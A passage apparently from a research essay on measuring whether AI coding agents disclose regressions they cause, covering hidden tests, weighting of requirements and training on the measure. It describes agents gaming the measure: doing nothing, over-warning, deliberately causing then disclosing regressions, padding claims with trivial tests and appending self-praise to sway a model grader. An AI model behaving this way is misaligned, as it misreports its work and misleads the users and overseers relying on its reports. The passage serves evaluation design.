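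It would also help to ask the agent directly whether anything that used to work might now be broken. The evaluator would need to ask this in a copy of the conversation, after saving the report, because asking in the real run might prompt the agent to go back and check. An agent that correctly names a problem missing from its report either knew about it or could work it out.

### What the tests can't capture

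Hidden tests check only the behavior somebody thought to write down. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that their tests don't measure whether the code is readable, is ready for release or does what the user wanted. Prohibitions, such as the rule against sending booking details to an outside service, are especially hard to test.

The tests can also be wrong. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing model disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from tests written by hand for the benchmark, but with 32.4% of those from tests taken from the projects' own pull requests. The reviewer may have been wrong in some of these cases, but if close to a third of the verdicts are in doubt, a small residual or a difference of a few points in retention is not meaningful.

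The formulas also give every requirement the same weight, although losing the overlap rule sends two groups to the same room and a wrong column name in the export is a nuisance. Evaluators could ask users to rate the harm from each possible failure before the runs begin, then report a weighted score alongside the unweighted one. The ratings would differ between companies, so the weighted score shouldn't replace the unweighted one.

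### When agents train on the measure

Developers would probably want to train agents on a measure like this, but most of its parts are easy to exploit when used alone. An agent that changes nothing has perfect retention, and one that warns about everything has a perfect disclosure rate. If the reward for disclosing a regression were larger than the penalty for causing it, an agent could gain reward by causing regressions and disclosing them. Training should therefore reward intact code most, a disclosed regression less, an undisclosed one less still, and a denied one least.

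If agents earn credit for supported claims, they could also game the check against the records by running many trivial tests and citing them all. Evaluators could expose some of these tests by running them on a deliberately broken program, but agents might then learn to write tests that catch only the kinds of damage the evaluators introduce.

If another model grades the reports, it may reward confidence instead of accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite the SALMON project, where an assistant learned to append claims that its own answers were helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. But in another experiment they cite, model graders preferred persuasive replies with no information about the task in less than 1% of comparisons. Because the risk depends on the grader, developers should test it with both kinds of reply before using it in training.

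Hidden tests become less useful once an agent has trained on them, even if it never reads them, because it gradually learns from the reward what they check. *SpecBench* showed how far visible and held-out scores can diverge. Developers should therefore keep some projects out of training entirely, and use different requests and report judges for them. If the disclosure rate rises on the training projects but not on these, the agent has learned to score well on the measure rather than to tell users what it broke.
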